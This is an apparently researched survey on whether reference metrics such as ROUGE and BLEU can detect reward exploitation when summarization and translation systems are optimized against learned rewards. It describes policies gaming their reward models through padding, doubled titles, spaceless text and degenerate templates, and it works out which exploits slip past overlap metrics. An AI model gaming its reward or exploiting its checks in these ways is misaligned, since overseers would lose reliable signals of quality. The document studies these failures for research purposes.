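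He and colleagues found a more direct form of this problem in BARTScore, which scores a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it. They built a version of the metric on each of four language models and used the same four to write summaries. Each version gave its highest score to the summaries written by its own model. The bias was weaker when the metric compared the summary with a reference text.

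## OpenAI's Reddit summarizer: ROUGE before and after optimization

Most tests of summarization metrics use ordinary systems, but Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy against a learned reward. They collected human judgments of its summaries at several strengths of optimization and also measured ROUGE. Their models are small by current standards, but few later experiments offer all three kinds of evidence on one task.

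Reddit users often add a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), to a long post. The researchers filtered about three million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and used the posters' own summaries as references. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. Hired labelers chose the better of two candidate summaries, and the researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. On one subset, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even a very good metric would often rank a pair differently from a labeler.

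The team first trained a language model to imitate the references. This *supervised model* was the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training ran for a million sampled summaries with a KL penalty weight of 0.05. The final policies had a KL divergence of 18 nats from the supervised model at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion.

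Labelers preferred summaries from the smaller of these *feedback models* to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. On a seven-point scale, they gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the references.

Length explains some of the gain. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies drifted to the maximum length allowed. After controlling for length, labelers preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the references 65% of the time, down from 70%. That is still a clear improvement, so a good detector of exploitation should not have flagged the model.

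### Lower ROUGE from a better policy

At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, the feedback models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models. The feedback models were still better, so anyone who took the lower score as evidence of exploitation would have been wrong to reject them.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. By a hand count that treats "I'm" as two words, the supervised and feedback summaries each share 11 words with his own summary. The feedback summary is longer (29 words against 25), so its ROUGE-1 F1 is lower (0.44 against 0.48). It is longer partly because it includes two facts that the supervised summary leaves out, that this is his first ever date and that he is nervous. ROUGE gives no credit for "nervous" because his own summary uses "terrified".

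At higher temperatures the result reversed, and the feedback models scored higher on ROUGE than their supervised counterparts. Stiennon and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that PPO concentrates probability on fewer outputs, so random sampling harms the feedback models' summaries less. ROUGE could therefore suggest reward exploitation at one temperature but not at another, even for the same pair of models. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature affected ROUGE more than increasing model size did.

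Other work gives some support for the small drop at low temperature. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their supervised model scored slightly higher on ROUGE than their PPO model, yet annotators preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70% of the time at the two largest sizes. In Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial that uses the same software, the average reward rises during training, but the final policy has a lower ROUGE score than the supervised model.

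The supervised model was trained on the reference summaries, which probably gives it an advantage on ROUGE. The CNN/DailyMail news articles offer a partial test of this, because neither the supervised nor the feedback model had trained on that dataset's references. On these articles, the feedback models scored higher on both ROUGE and labelers' ratings. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the news references had a much higher ROUGE score than the feedback model, but its human rating was only slightly better (5.40 out of 7, against 5.25). Its summaries were also much longer, which complicates the comparison. Still, the pattern suggests that ROUGE is more trustworthy when neither system was trained on the references.

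ROUGE does not always fall when a policy improves. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a much smaller model, T5-small, on the same Reddit data. With their best reward model, ROUGE rose during reinforcement learning before overfitting began. A small model may imitate the references so poorly at first that better summaries are also closer to them. But nobody judged the final summaries by hand, so the rise in ROUGE doesn't prove that they improved.

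*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) provides a clearer counterexample. It compares four systems on CNN/DailyMail, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and DR-PO is the paper's proposed reinforcement learning method.

| System | GPT-4 win rate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.0% | 20.7 | 15.7 |
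| PPO | 8.5% | 23.6 | 18.6 |
| Supervised on CNN/DailyMail | 10.5% | 25.6 | 20.0 |
| DR-PO | 12.0% | 29.5 | 22.9 |

Both ROUGE scores rank the four systems in the same order as GPT-4 does. This is modest evidence, because a single metric would match that order by chance one time in 24. The gaps between neighbouring systems are also 2 to 4 points of ROUGE-1, much larger than a slight drop.

### Why agreement with labelers fell

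Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often various scores agreed with a labeler on which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy at the same temperature, so differences between policies could not affect the result.

| Agreement with a labeler | 6.7B supervised samples | 6.7B feedback samples |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
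| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Choosing the one that copies more of the post | 56.4% | 52.7% |

On the supervised samples, ROUGE was no better at picking the summary labelers preferred than choosing the longer one, and on the feedback samples it was no better than chance. Labelers also agreed less with one another on the feedback samples, and the reward model agreed less with the labelers, so ROUGE's drop doesn't by itself show that optimization broke the metric. If the policy writes consistently good summaries, any two will be closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

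Other evidence from the same project supports this explanation. The researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature samples from one optimized policy, but about 80% when comparing a supervised sample with a reference. From the released comparisons, Gooding and Mansoor cite one pair of similar summaries on which 22 votes split evenly and another pair on which the verdict was unanimous.

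A rough calculation can separate noisy labels from a failing metric. Suppose that one summary in each pair is truly better, that a labeler picks it with probability $q$ and ROUGE with probability $m$, and that their errors are independent. If $A$ is the agreement between two labelers and $G$ is the agreement between ROUGE and a labeler, then

$$2A-1=(2q-1)^2, \qquad 2G-1=(2q-1)(2m-1)$$

This gives $q = 0.82$ and $m = 0.61$ on the supervised samples, and $q = 0.73$ and $m = 0.50$ on the feedback samples. If ROUGE had kept its accuracy of 61%, the noisier labels would still have lowered its agreement with labelers from 57% to about 55%, which accounts for about two of the seven points it lost.

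Pairs of similar quality are also harder for a metric to rank, even with perfect labels. The reward model's accuracy, by the same calculation, fell from 81% to 77%, which gives a rough idea of how much harder. If ROUGE had lost accuracy in proportion, its agreement would have been about 54%, still above the 49.9% observed.

So ROUGE's agreement with labelers probably did fall on the optimized policy's summaries, but by less than the raw figures suggest. This estimate is uncertain because the standard error is 2.1 points for ROUGE's agreement on those samples and 5.9 points for agreement between labelers. The calculation also treats every pair as equally difficult.

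These figures compare summaries from the same policy, so they are mostly relevant to best-of-N sampling. Choosing among the feedback model's outputs by ROUGE would have been about as good as choosing at random. The over-optimized policies are a better test of whether ROUGE can detect a decline between two policies.

### What over-optimized summaries look like

To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version with different KL penalties and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Halving the penalty weight from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the policy's KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. Human preference rose under light optimization and then fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. Gao and colleagues later found the same general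 rise and fall with a simulated judge.

OpenAI adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written references. Reference texts may therefore be useful even without word matching. If a policy's average reward is higher than that of nearly every human summary, the reward model is probably scoring a kind of text it has rarely seen.

The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from a policy about 250 nats from the supervised model. Each summary has at most 48 tokens, so this is at least 5.2 nats per token, and a typical token is roughly 180 times as probable under this policy as under the supervised model. The summaries are variations on a template in which someone "stubbornly postponees" something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", with effects that are bad "thoghtwise". Most end with an insult and a plea for help. The summaries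 still convey the rough gist of each post.

The paper gives no ROUGE scores for these policies, but one can work out the scores of the printed samples. One of the posts is by a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics, and OpenAI printed two normal summaries of it alongside the over-optimized one. These are the scores of all three against the reference in the paper:

| Summary of the gymnastics post | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
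|---|---|---|
| Normal, beginning "I want to do gymnastics" | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Normal, beginning "28yo guy would like to" | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Over-optimized | 0.08 | 0 |

Over all eight samples, ROUGE-1 F1 averages 0.09 and ROUGE-2 is zero. If the samples are typical, ROUGE would have fallen obviously, and by far more than the slight drop that accompanied real improvement. But the researchers may have chosen these eight because they were striking. The policy is also an extreme case, since the good policies were only 14 to 18 nats from their starting points. A detector would be most useful between the good policies and this one, where quality has just begun to fall, and these samples don't show how ROUGE behaves there.

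*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a different kind of collapse in a reproduction of OpenAI's pipeline. Two of the one-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and earned higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had started writing without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The reward model was weak to begin with, agreeing with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

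Huang and colleagues report ROUGE only for their supervised models, but on sentences without spaces the score would drop to nearly zero. ROUGE splits text into words at the spaces, so it would treat each of these sentences as one long word that matches nothing. chrF compares characters and usually ignores spaces, so it would hardly change. Anyone monitoring both would see them disagree sharply, which is a reason to read some outputs.

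### Exploits that overlap barely registers

A policy can exploit its reward and still write fluent, on-topic summaries. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes annotators checking 200 Reddit summaries for reward hacking. They counted a summary as reward hacking if it was not concise, contained irrelevant information or merely repeated the post.

In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, reward models sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with an added "What should I do?" or a doubled title. Both are exploits of this milder kind. If a policy learned to add the question to every summary, ROUGE-1 F1 for the second normal summary of the gymnastics post would rise from 0.42 to 0.47, because "I" and "do" both match words in the reference. ROUGE-2 would fall only from 0.24 to 0.22.

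There is a simple rule behind this. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $k$ words with $M$ matches, ROUGE-1 F1 is $F = 2M/(m+k)$. If a policy adds $\Delta k$ words, of which $\Delta M$ match, the score rises whenever

$$\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta k} > \frac{F}{2}$$

At a score of 0.42, only about one added word in five has to match the reference to keep F1 from falling. Common words such as "I", "to" and "the" may be enough. Padding lowered F1 in the earlier example of the committee's vote because that output already contained the entire reference, so no extra word could match. Real summaries overlap much less with their references, so padding, which tended to increase the reward models' scores, lowers F1 less and sometimes raises it.

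Repeating a post's title is a somewhat easier exploit to detect. For the post about the beach date, the title alone has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.38, the title written twice scores 0.33, and the feedback model's proper summary scores 0.44. If a policy replaced one such summary in ten with a doubled title, its average would fall by about 0.01, or one point on the usual 100-point scale. A drop that small is hard to distinguish from the effect of a harmless change in wording, although a reader would notice the repetition immediately.

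ROUGE can also be worse than the reward model at detecting errors of meaning. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or lied, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Swapping two names or nouns does not change ROUGE-1.

### ROUGE as the target

The researchers also used ROUGE to choose summaries. They drew up to 2,048 samples per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, kept the one with the highest ROUGE, and had labelers compare it with the reference summary. They did the same with three reward models. The standard formula gives a KL divergence of 6.6 nats between best-of-2,048 sampling and the supervised model.

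Human preference peaked earlier and much lower with ROUGE as the target than with any of the reward models, and it seemed to decline faster afterwards. Researchers who train on ROUGE by reinforcement learning have also found that higher scores don't reliably mean better summaries. A rising ROUGE score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model isn't exploiting its reward. ROUGE rose in this test because a larger $N$ can only raise the best score, but past the peak people liked the summaries less.

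PPO moved further in KL distance than best-of-N, as it did in Gao and colleagues' later experiments. But at the same average reward, labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good.

An exact copy of the reference gets a perfect ROUGE score, but a labeler comparing the two has no reason to prefer either, so the copy's expected preference rate is 50%. Labelers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the larger model's 70% of the time. When a policy writes better summaries than the references, both further improvement and decline can lower ROUGE.

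## News summaries by GPT-3: lower scores and stronger human preference

On Reddit posts, the optimized policy that people preferred lost only a little ROUGE. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three summarizers on news articles and found a much larger gap in ROUGE. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 received an article and a request to summarize it in a set number of sentences, with no examples. BRIO was trained on the datasets' own reference summaries and also trained to give higher probability to candidate summaries with higher ROUGE. T0 was trained on prompts for many language tasks, including news summarization.

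The researchers scored all three on the CNN part of CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

| System | CNN ROUGE-1 | CNN ROUGE-L | CNN BERTScore | XSum ROUGE-1 | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 38.5 | 31.4 | 0.864 | 49.7 | 41.0 | 0.901 |
| T0 | 35.1 | 28.5 | 0.859 | 44.2 | 35.8 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3 | 31.9 | 24.7 | 0.858 | 28.8 | 20.6 | 0.869 |

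GPT-3 came last on every measure. For the human study, annotators read 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022 and picked the best and worst of the three summaries. Three people judged each article. These are the shares of articles on which each system got the most votes, counting ties:

| System | CNN best | CNN worst | BBC best | BBC worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
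| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |

Annotators often disagreed about which summary was best, but GPT-3's lead is too large to be due to chance. Length doesn't seem to explain it either, since the researchers found little relation between a summary's length and its votes. On BBC articles, the system with the highest ROUGE score was the one annotators most often called the worst.

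The scores and the votes are for summaries of different articles, because the standard test sets are older than the 2022 news that annotators read. Treating them as conflicting therefore assumes that people would also have preferred GPT-3's summaries of the older articles. ROUGE was also not a fixed measure for BRIO, in this report's sense, because BRIO was trained using ROUGE. But T0 was not, and it still scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE even though annotators preferred GPT-3's summaries.

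This comparison covers finished models rather than a policy undergoing reward optimization, and Goyal and colleagues did not know how OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so there is no learned reward to plot against ROUGE. The comparison can still show how much lower better text can score on a reference metric. Among older systems, ROUGE usually ranked two systems correctly when they were 5 to 10 points apart. Here it ranked them incorrectly at gaps of 7 ROUGE-1 points on CNN and 21 on XSum. BERTScore also put GPT-3 clearly below both other systems on XSum. A threshold that rejected any model after a drop of ten ROUGE points would have rejected the summaries that readers liked best on XSum.

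A true collapse can produce even lower scores. The over-optimized Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues printed average about 9 points of ROUGE-1, compared with 29 for GPT-3 on XSum. But how far a score can fall harmlessly before it indicates a collapse depends on the dataset, and nobody can determine that from the score alone.

Goyal and colleagues concluded that reference-based metrics cannot reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries. They also found the reference-free metrics they tried, which compare a summary with its article, unreliable for this purpose. They attributed this partly to researchers having developed and checked those metrics on the output of earlier systems.

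### Flaws in the stored references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) supply the missing human ratings on the standard test articles in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. Crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to its article and rated its relevance from 1 to 5. They also rated the stored references, without knowing which summaries were references.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail faithful | CNN/DailyMail relevance | XSum faithful | XSum relevance |
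|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored references | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |
| BRIO | 94% | 4.40 | 58% | 3.89 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 98% | 4.49 | 77% | 4.33 |

The stored references got the lowest rating in every column. XSum's references are so unfaithful because each one is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the summarizer receives only the rest. The opening often gives a full name, a place or a number that never appears again, so the remaining text doesn't support it.

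A model trained on such references learns to include these details, and it has to guess them because it has no source for them. This is a likely reason why only 58% of BRIO's XSum summaries were faithful. Just five examples in the prompt led GPT-3 to do some of the same, which cut its share of faithful summaries from 97% to 77%. On XSum, ROUGE therefore partly rewards resemblance to bad references.

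To compare GPT-3 with good human work, the researchers hired six freelance writers to summarize articles from both datasets. GPT-3's summaries were clearly better than the stored references. Annotators were split about evenly between GPT-3's summaries and the freelancers', although the freelancers paraphrased much more.

Reference quality also affected how well the metrics matched human ratings. At the system level, Kendall's $\tau$ between ROUGE-L and relevance was 0.72 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.30 on XSum. For faithfulness, it was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.27 on XSum, so the XSum systems with higher ROUGE-L tended to produce less faithful summaries. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues replaced the XSum references with the freelancers' summaries, ROUGE-L correlated much more strongly with the relevance ratings.

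### Why distance from a weak reference misleads

A simplified geometric picture explains these results. Suppose that one can represent summaries as points, with an ideal summary at the origin. The output is then an error vector $\mathbf{o}$ and the reference an error vector $\mathbf{r}$. A reference metric measures how far apart they are:

$$\|\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{r}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{o}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2\,\|\mathbf{o}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|\cos\theta$$

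The first term is the output's own error, which is what we want to measure. The second term is the same for every output. The third depends on $\theta$, the angle between the two errors, and reduces the distance when the output shares the reference's flaws.

As the output improves, the first term falls with the square of the output's error, while the third falls only in proportion to that error. If the resemblance is modest, with $\cos\theta = 0.2$, the third term is 0.4 times the size of the first when the output is as flawed as the reference. When the output's error is a tenth of the reference's, the third term is four times as large as the first, so the metric mostly measures which of the reference's flaws the output shares.

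Removing those flaws from an output makes its score worse. If the reference's error has length 1, an output with only half of the same flaws lies 0.5 away from the reference, while a flawless output lies 1 away. A policy that moved from the first output to the second would seem to have become twice as bad. A new reference with unrelated flaws of the same size would rank the two outputs correctly, at distances of 1.12 and 1. Replacing XSum's opening sentences with the freelancers' summaries as references had roughly this effect.

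In this picture, averaging the squared distance over $K$ references with unrelated flaws shrinks the typical size of the third term by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so ten references cut it to about a third. However, flaws that all the writers share don't average out.

### Better references and more of them

CNN/DailyMail's references also look weak compared with other human summaries. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the original references for 100 articles against ten crowdsourced summaries of each article. On n-gram metrics, with one exception, the original references scored lower than every system's outputs, including those of systems from 2017 to 2019.

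Even good human summaries match one another poorly. In the same study, human-written summaries of one article averaged a ROUGE-L of about 28 out of 100 when scored against the others. The choice of reference can therefore change which system ranks first. The researchers repeatedly drew one reference per article at random, ranked 20 systems with it, and compared the rankings. The average $\tau$ between two such rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT. For ROUGE-1, about a quarter of system pairs swapped places when the references changed. ROUGE, scored against the best-matching reference, needed 5 to 10 references per article to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

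People monitoring a training run normally use the same references throughout, so this instability would not appear as noise between successive saved versions of the policy. ROUGE could fall smoothly with one set of references and rise smoothly with another. Scoring the same outputs against a second, independently written set is an easy way to check whether the trend depends on the references.

New references cost money, so Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, tried having GPT-3.5 rewrite existing ones. It produced ten versions of each reference translation, with instructions to vary features such as word order, tone and formality. Each system's translation got the score of its best match. The table shows the share of pairs of translation systems that each metric put in the same order as human experts, across three language pairs.

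| Metric | One reference | With ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| chrF | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| BLEURT | 84.7% | 84.7% |

The rewrites removed about a fifth of the mistakes that BLEU and BERTScore made, but BLEU with eleven references was still less accurate than COMET or BLEURT with one. The trained metrics gained little, presumably because they had already learned to accept paraphrases. Tang and colleagues also found that the benefit levelled off for neural metrics, and they suggest that using more than 20 references may not be worthwhile.

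Rewriting references can only fix differences in wording. If an XSum reference contains an unsupported name, ten paraphrases of it will all contain that name, and none will add an important fact that the original left out. Rewriting could also mislead anyone checking a learned reward. If the policy drifts toward the usual style of language models, references in that style will match its summaries better, whether or not the summaries have improved.

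The wording of a reference can matter more than the number of references. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had people reword reference translations as freely as they could. BLEU scores were much lower against the reworded references, but across 22 translation systems they agreed better with human judgment on each reworded set than on the set it came from. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary reference translations contain stock phrasing that machine translations also use, and matching it raises the score without indicating much about quality. Combining all four sets gave no better agreement than combining the two ordinary ones.

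For current language models, extra references may not help at all. Casola and colleagues had three graduate students rate one-sentence summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. People wrote some of the summaries, and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote the rest. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries, and adding references left the correlations unchanged or slightly lower. Extra references consistently helped on the older systems' CNN/DailyMail summaries. The difference may be partly because the newer summaries varied little in quality, with average relevance of 4.22 out of 5 for the human summaries and between 4.07 and 4.26 for the four models.

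### Results on recent models

Human references are sometimes still better than model outputs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human references with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five datasets covering Chinese fiction, science news, groups of news stories, recorded academic talks and European Union law. Annotators ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but they scored lower on coherence than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude. The human advantage in content grew when the researchers commissioned new summaries that the models could not have seen in training.

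Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated language models by asking for one overall preference, which lets fluency hide missing content. This may have helped GPT-3 in the 2022 study. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues asked about faithfulness separately and GPT-3 still beat the stored references. The overall rankings in Liu and colleagues' study also favored summaries written by people. The quality of the references probably matters more. CNN/DailyMail's references are highlights and XSum's are opening sentences, and neither kind was written as a summary to replace the article. Where references are better than the outputs, a falling overlap score is more likely to mean lost content, though Liu and colleagues did not test reference metrics this way.

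Other recent work suggests that human and model summaries differ in style as well as quality. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, scored human summaries of the same paper against one another and found that they had higher BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore than summaries by language models. Human summaries seem to resemble one another in ways that the models' summaries do not, which raises all three scores.

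How much this matters depends on how many acceptable wordings there are. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found weak or negative correlations between human judgments and both ROUGE and BLEU on most of its datasets of model-written summaries. The exception was patents, where ROUGE-1 did well, which the paper attributes to the exact terminology that patents require. German law appears to be similar. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, examiners graded answers without knowing who had written them. Their grades for 15 model-written answers had a correlation of 0.68 with ROUGE and 0.59 with BERTScore. With so few answers, the 95% interval for ROUGE runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, so the correlation is probably real but could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

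## Translation systems optimized for BLEURT: improvement in one study, collapse in another

The GPT-3 comparison had no learned reward to compare with ROUGE, but several translation studies have both a learned reward and a similar metric, BLEU. Three research groups optimized translation systems for BLEURT, a trained metric that predicts human ratings by comparing an output with a reference, and also measured BLEU. BLEU fell in all three studies, sometimes by a quarter or more. In one study, professional translators found fewer errors in the optimized system's output, but in another, the system turned hundreds of unrelated English sentences into the same German praise of a hotel.

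### Fine-tuning for BLEURT

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, started with ordinary translation models. For each source sentence $x$, the model proposes ten candidates by beam search, which builds translations piece by piece and keeps only the most probable partial ones. BLEURT scores the candidates, and training compares the best, $y^+$, with the worst, $y^-$:

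$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; m - f_\theta(y^+\mid x) + f_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big), \qquad m = \alpha\,\big[r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the translation model's own score for a candidate and $r$ is its BLEURT score. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the better candidate above the worse one by the margin $m$, which grows with the difference between their BLEURT scores. Shu and colleagues call this the contrastive-margin loss. It has no KL penalty. An older variant lowers the score of the candidate the model currently ranks highest, instead of the score of the worst candidate. That made training unstable, because the highest-ranked candidate may be a good translation and a bad one can take its place.

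These are the scores before and after fine-tuning:

| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian–English | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian–English | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese–English | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

The paper describes the Japanese–English gain as 31%, but this version of BLEURT can give negative scores, so the percentage depends on where zero lies on the scale. The gain was 0.048, a tenth of the standard deviation of BLEURT scores for single translations by the original models (0.48). That is modest next to a loss of eight BLEU points. The wording changed a great deal, as turning an old Japanese–English translation into the new one took an average of 12.3 word-level edits, in a test set whose sentences average about 26 words.

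Crowd workers compared translations from the fine-tuned and original models in three of the four directions. Three workers judged each of 50 sentences per direction, and the majority vote decided the result. Most workers could not read the source language, so they compared the translations with the reference.

| Criterion | All three directions: new better | Old better | Japanese–English: new better | Old better |
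|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (right meaning) | 24% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Fluency | 21% | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| Coverage (nothing missing) | 23% | 17% | 22% | 20% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves coverage, and that translations can get better while BLEU falls. The votes only weakly support the first claim. The coverage result, 23% wins to 17% losses on about 150 sentences, is roughly 35 wins to 25 losses, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Models fine-tuned for a smoothed version of BLEU did at least as well against the originals, winning 26% to 16% on adequacy. The votes do show that quality didn't collapse, since the judges were about evenly split on Japanese–English even though it lost 28% of its BLEU score.

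The researchers also examined 40 translations, ten from each dataset, for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 to be better than the original model's translation, 10 similar and 5 worse. Of the 25 improvements, 16 were in meaning, 6 in word order and 3 in coverage. This is useful evidence because the two metrics disagree about these translations. But the sample is small, and the judges had built the system. An increase of 0.3 is also several times the average gain, so these translations are weak evidence about the more typical small gains.

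BLEURT sometimes gave very different scores to translations of similar quality when a rare word was involved. In one constructed example, two translations of a sentence about a basketball player differ only in the player's surname, which is wrong in both, yet BLEURT scores them very differently. A model trained for long enough might learn to favour whichever rare words BLEURT overrates.

### Choosing translations by minimum Bayes risk

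A system can also be optimized for BLEURT without any training. Beam search looks for a highly probable translation, which tends to use common wording. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier et al., 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage". Beam search translates this literally as "with announcement". One human translator wrote "predictably", which is correct, but the model assigns it a far lower probability.

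Their alternative is *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, which picks the translation with the highest expected score on a chosen metric. It has four steps:

1. Sample 1,000 translations of the source sentence from the model.
2. Take one of them as a candidate and score it against each of the 1,000 samples, as though each were a reference.
3. Average those scores.
4. Repeat this for every sample and output the one with the highest average.

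For a set of samples $H$ and a metric $u$, the chosen translation is

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y\in H}\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{z\in H} u(y,z)$$

The samples that stand in for references are called *pseudo-references*. Suppose there are three samples, A, B and C, and each scores 1 against itself. If A and B score 0.8 against each other, A and C 0.3, and B and C 0.4, the averages are 0.70 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.57 for C. The method picks B, which has the highest average because it has the most in common with the other samples. A translation unrelated to the source will usually not be picked, because few other samples resemble it. The method takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 samples require a million BLEURT scores for each source sentence.

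Unlike training, MBR decoding has a built-in limit on how much more likely it can make any translation. It can only output a translation $y$ that appears among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_0(y\mid x)$. With 1,000 samples, no translation can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under ordinary sampling, so the KL distance cannot exceed $\log 1{,}000$, about 6.9 nats. A metric with serious errors can still lead MBR decoding to select bad translations, but only ones that the model already produces.

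Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. These are the results for English–German, including a second human translation scored against the first:

| Translations | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with smoothed BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
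| MBR with YiSi, an embedding-similarity metric | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

Choosing translations by BLEURT v0.2 lowered BLEU by nearly nine points but reduced error points by 18%, a statistically significant improvement. Major errors from wording that did not suit the context dropped from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU was a poor guide even without optimization, since it scored beam search output higher than a human translation that had less than a fifth as many error points. For German–English, BLEU fell from 33.1 to 28.4 and error points from 0.345 to 0.272, but the drop in error points was not statistically significant.

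The same table shows that BLEURT overrates the translations it selects. BLEURT v0.2 scores them at 79.0 and the human translation at 75.6, although they have more than four times as many error points as the human translation. The translations did improve, but their BLEURT score rose by more than the improvement justified. Selecting with v0.2 instead of v0.1 lowered BLEU by another 3.8 points, and the experts saw no further gain.

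### Nearly the same fall in BLEU, with the opposite result

Freitag and colleagues then repeated the English–German experiment with a weaker translation model, which had 93 million parameters instead of 375 million. This time professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 6.

| Translations | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
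| Larger model, MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Smaller model, beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Smaller model, MBR with BLEURT | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

These two studies give the cleanest comparison here because both optimized BLEURT with the same method on the same language pair. BLEU fell by 8.9 points in the study where quality rose and by 10.4 points in the one where quality fell badly, so nobody could have told the two cases apart using BLEU alone.

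BLEURT itself did better, provided that it used human references. MBR decoding raises a candidate's score against pseudo-references, whose quality is limited by the model that wrote them. Against the human reference, BLEURT rose by 7.4 points for the larger model but only 0.8 for the smaller one. A large gain against pseudo-references that mostly disappeared against human references would have been a warning.

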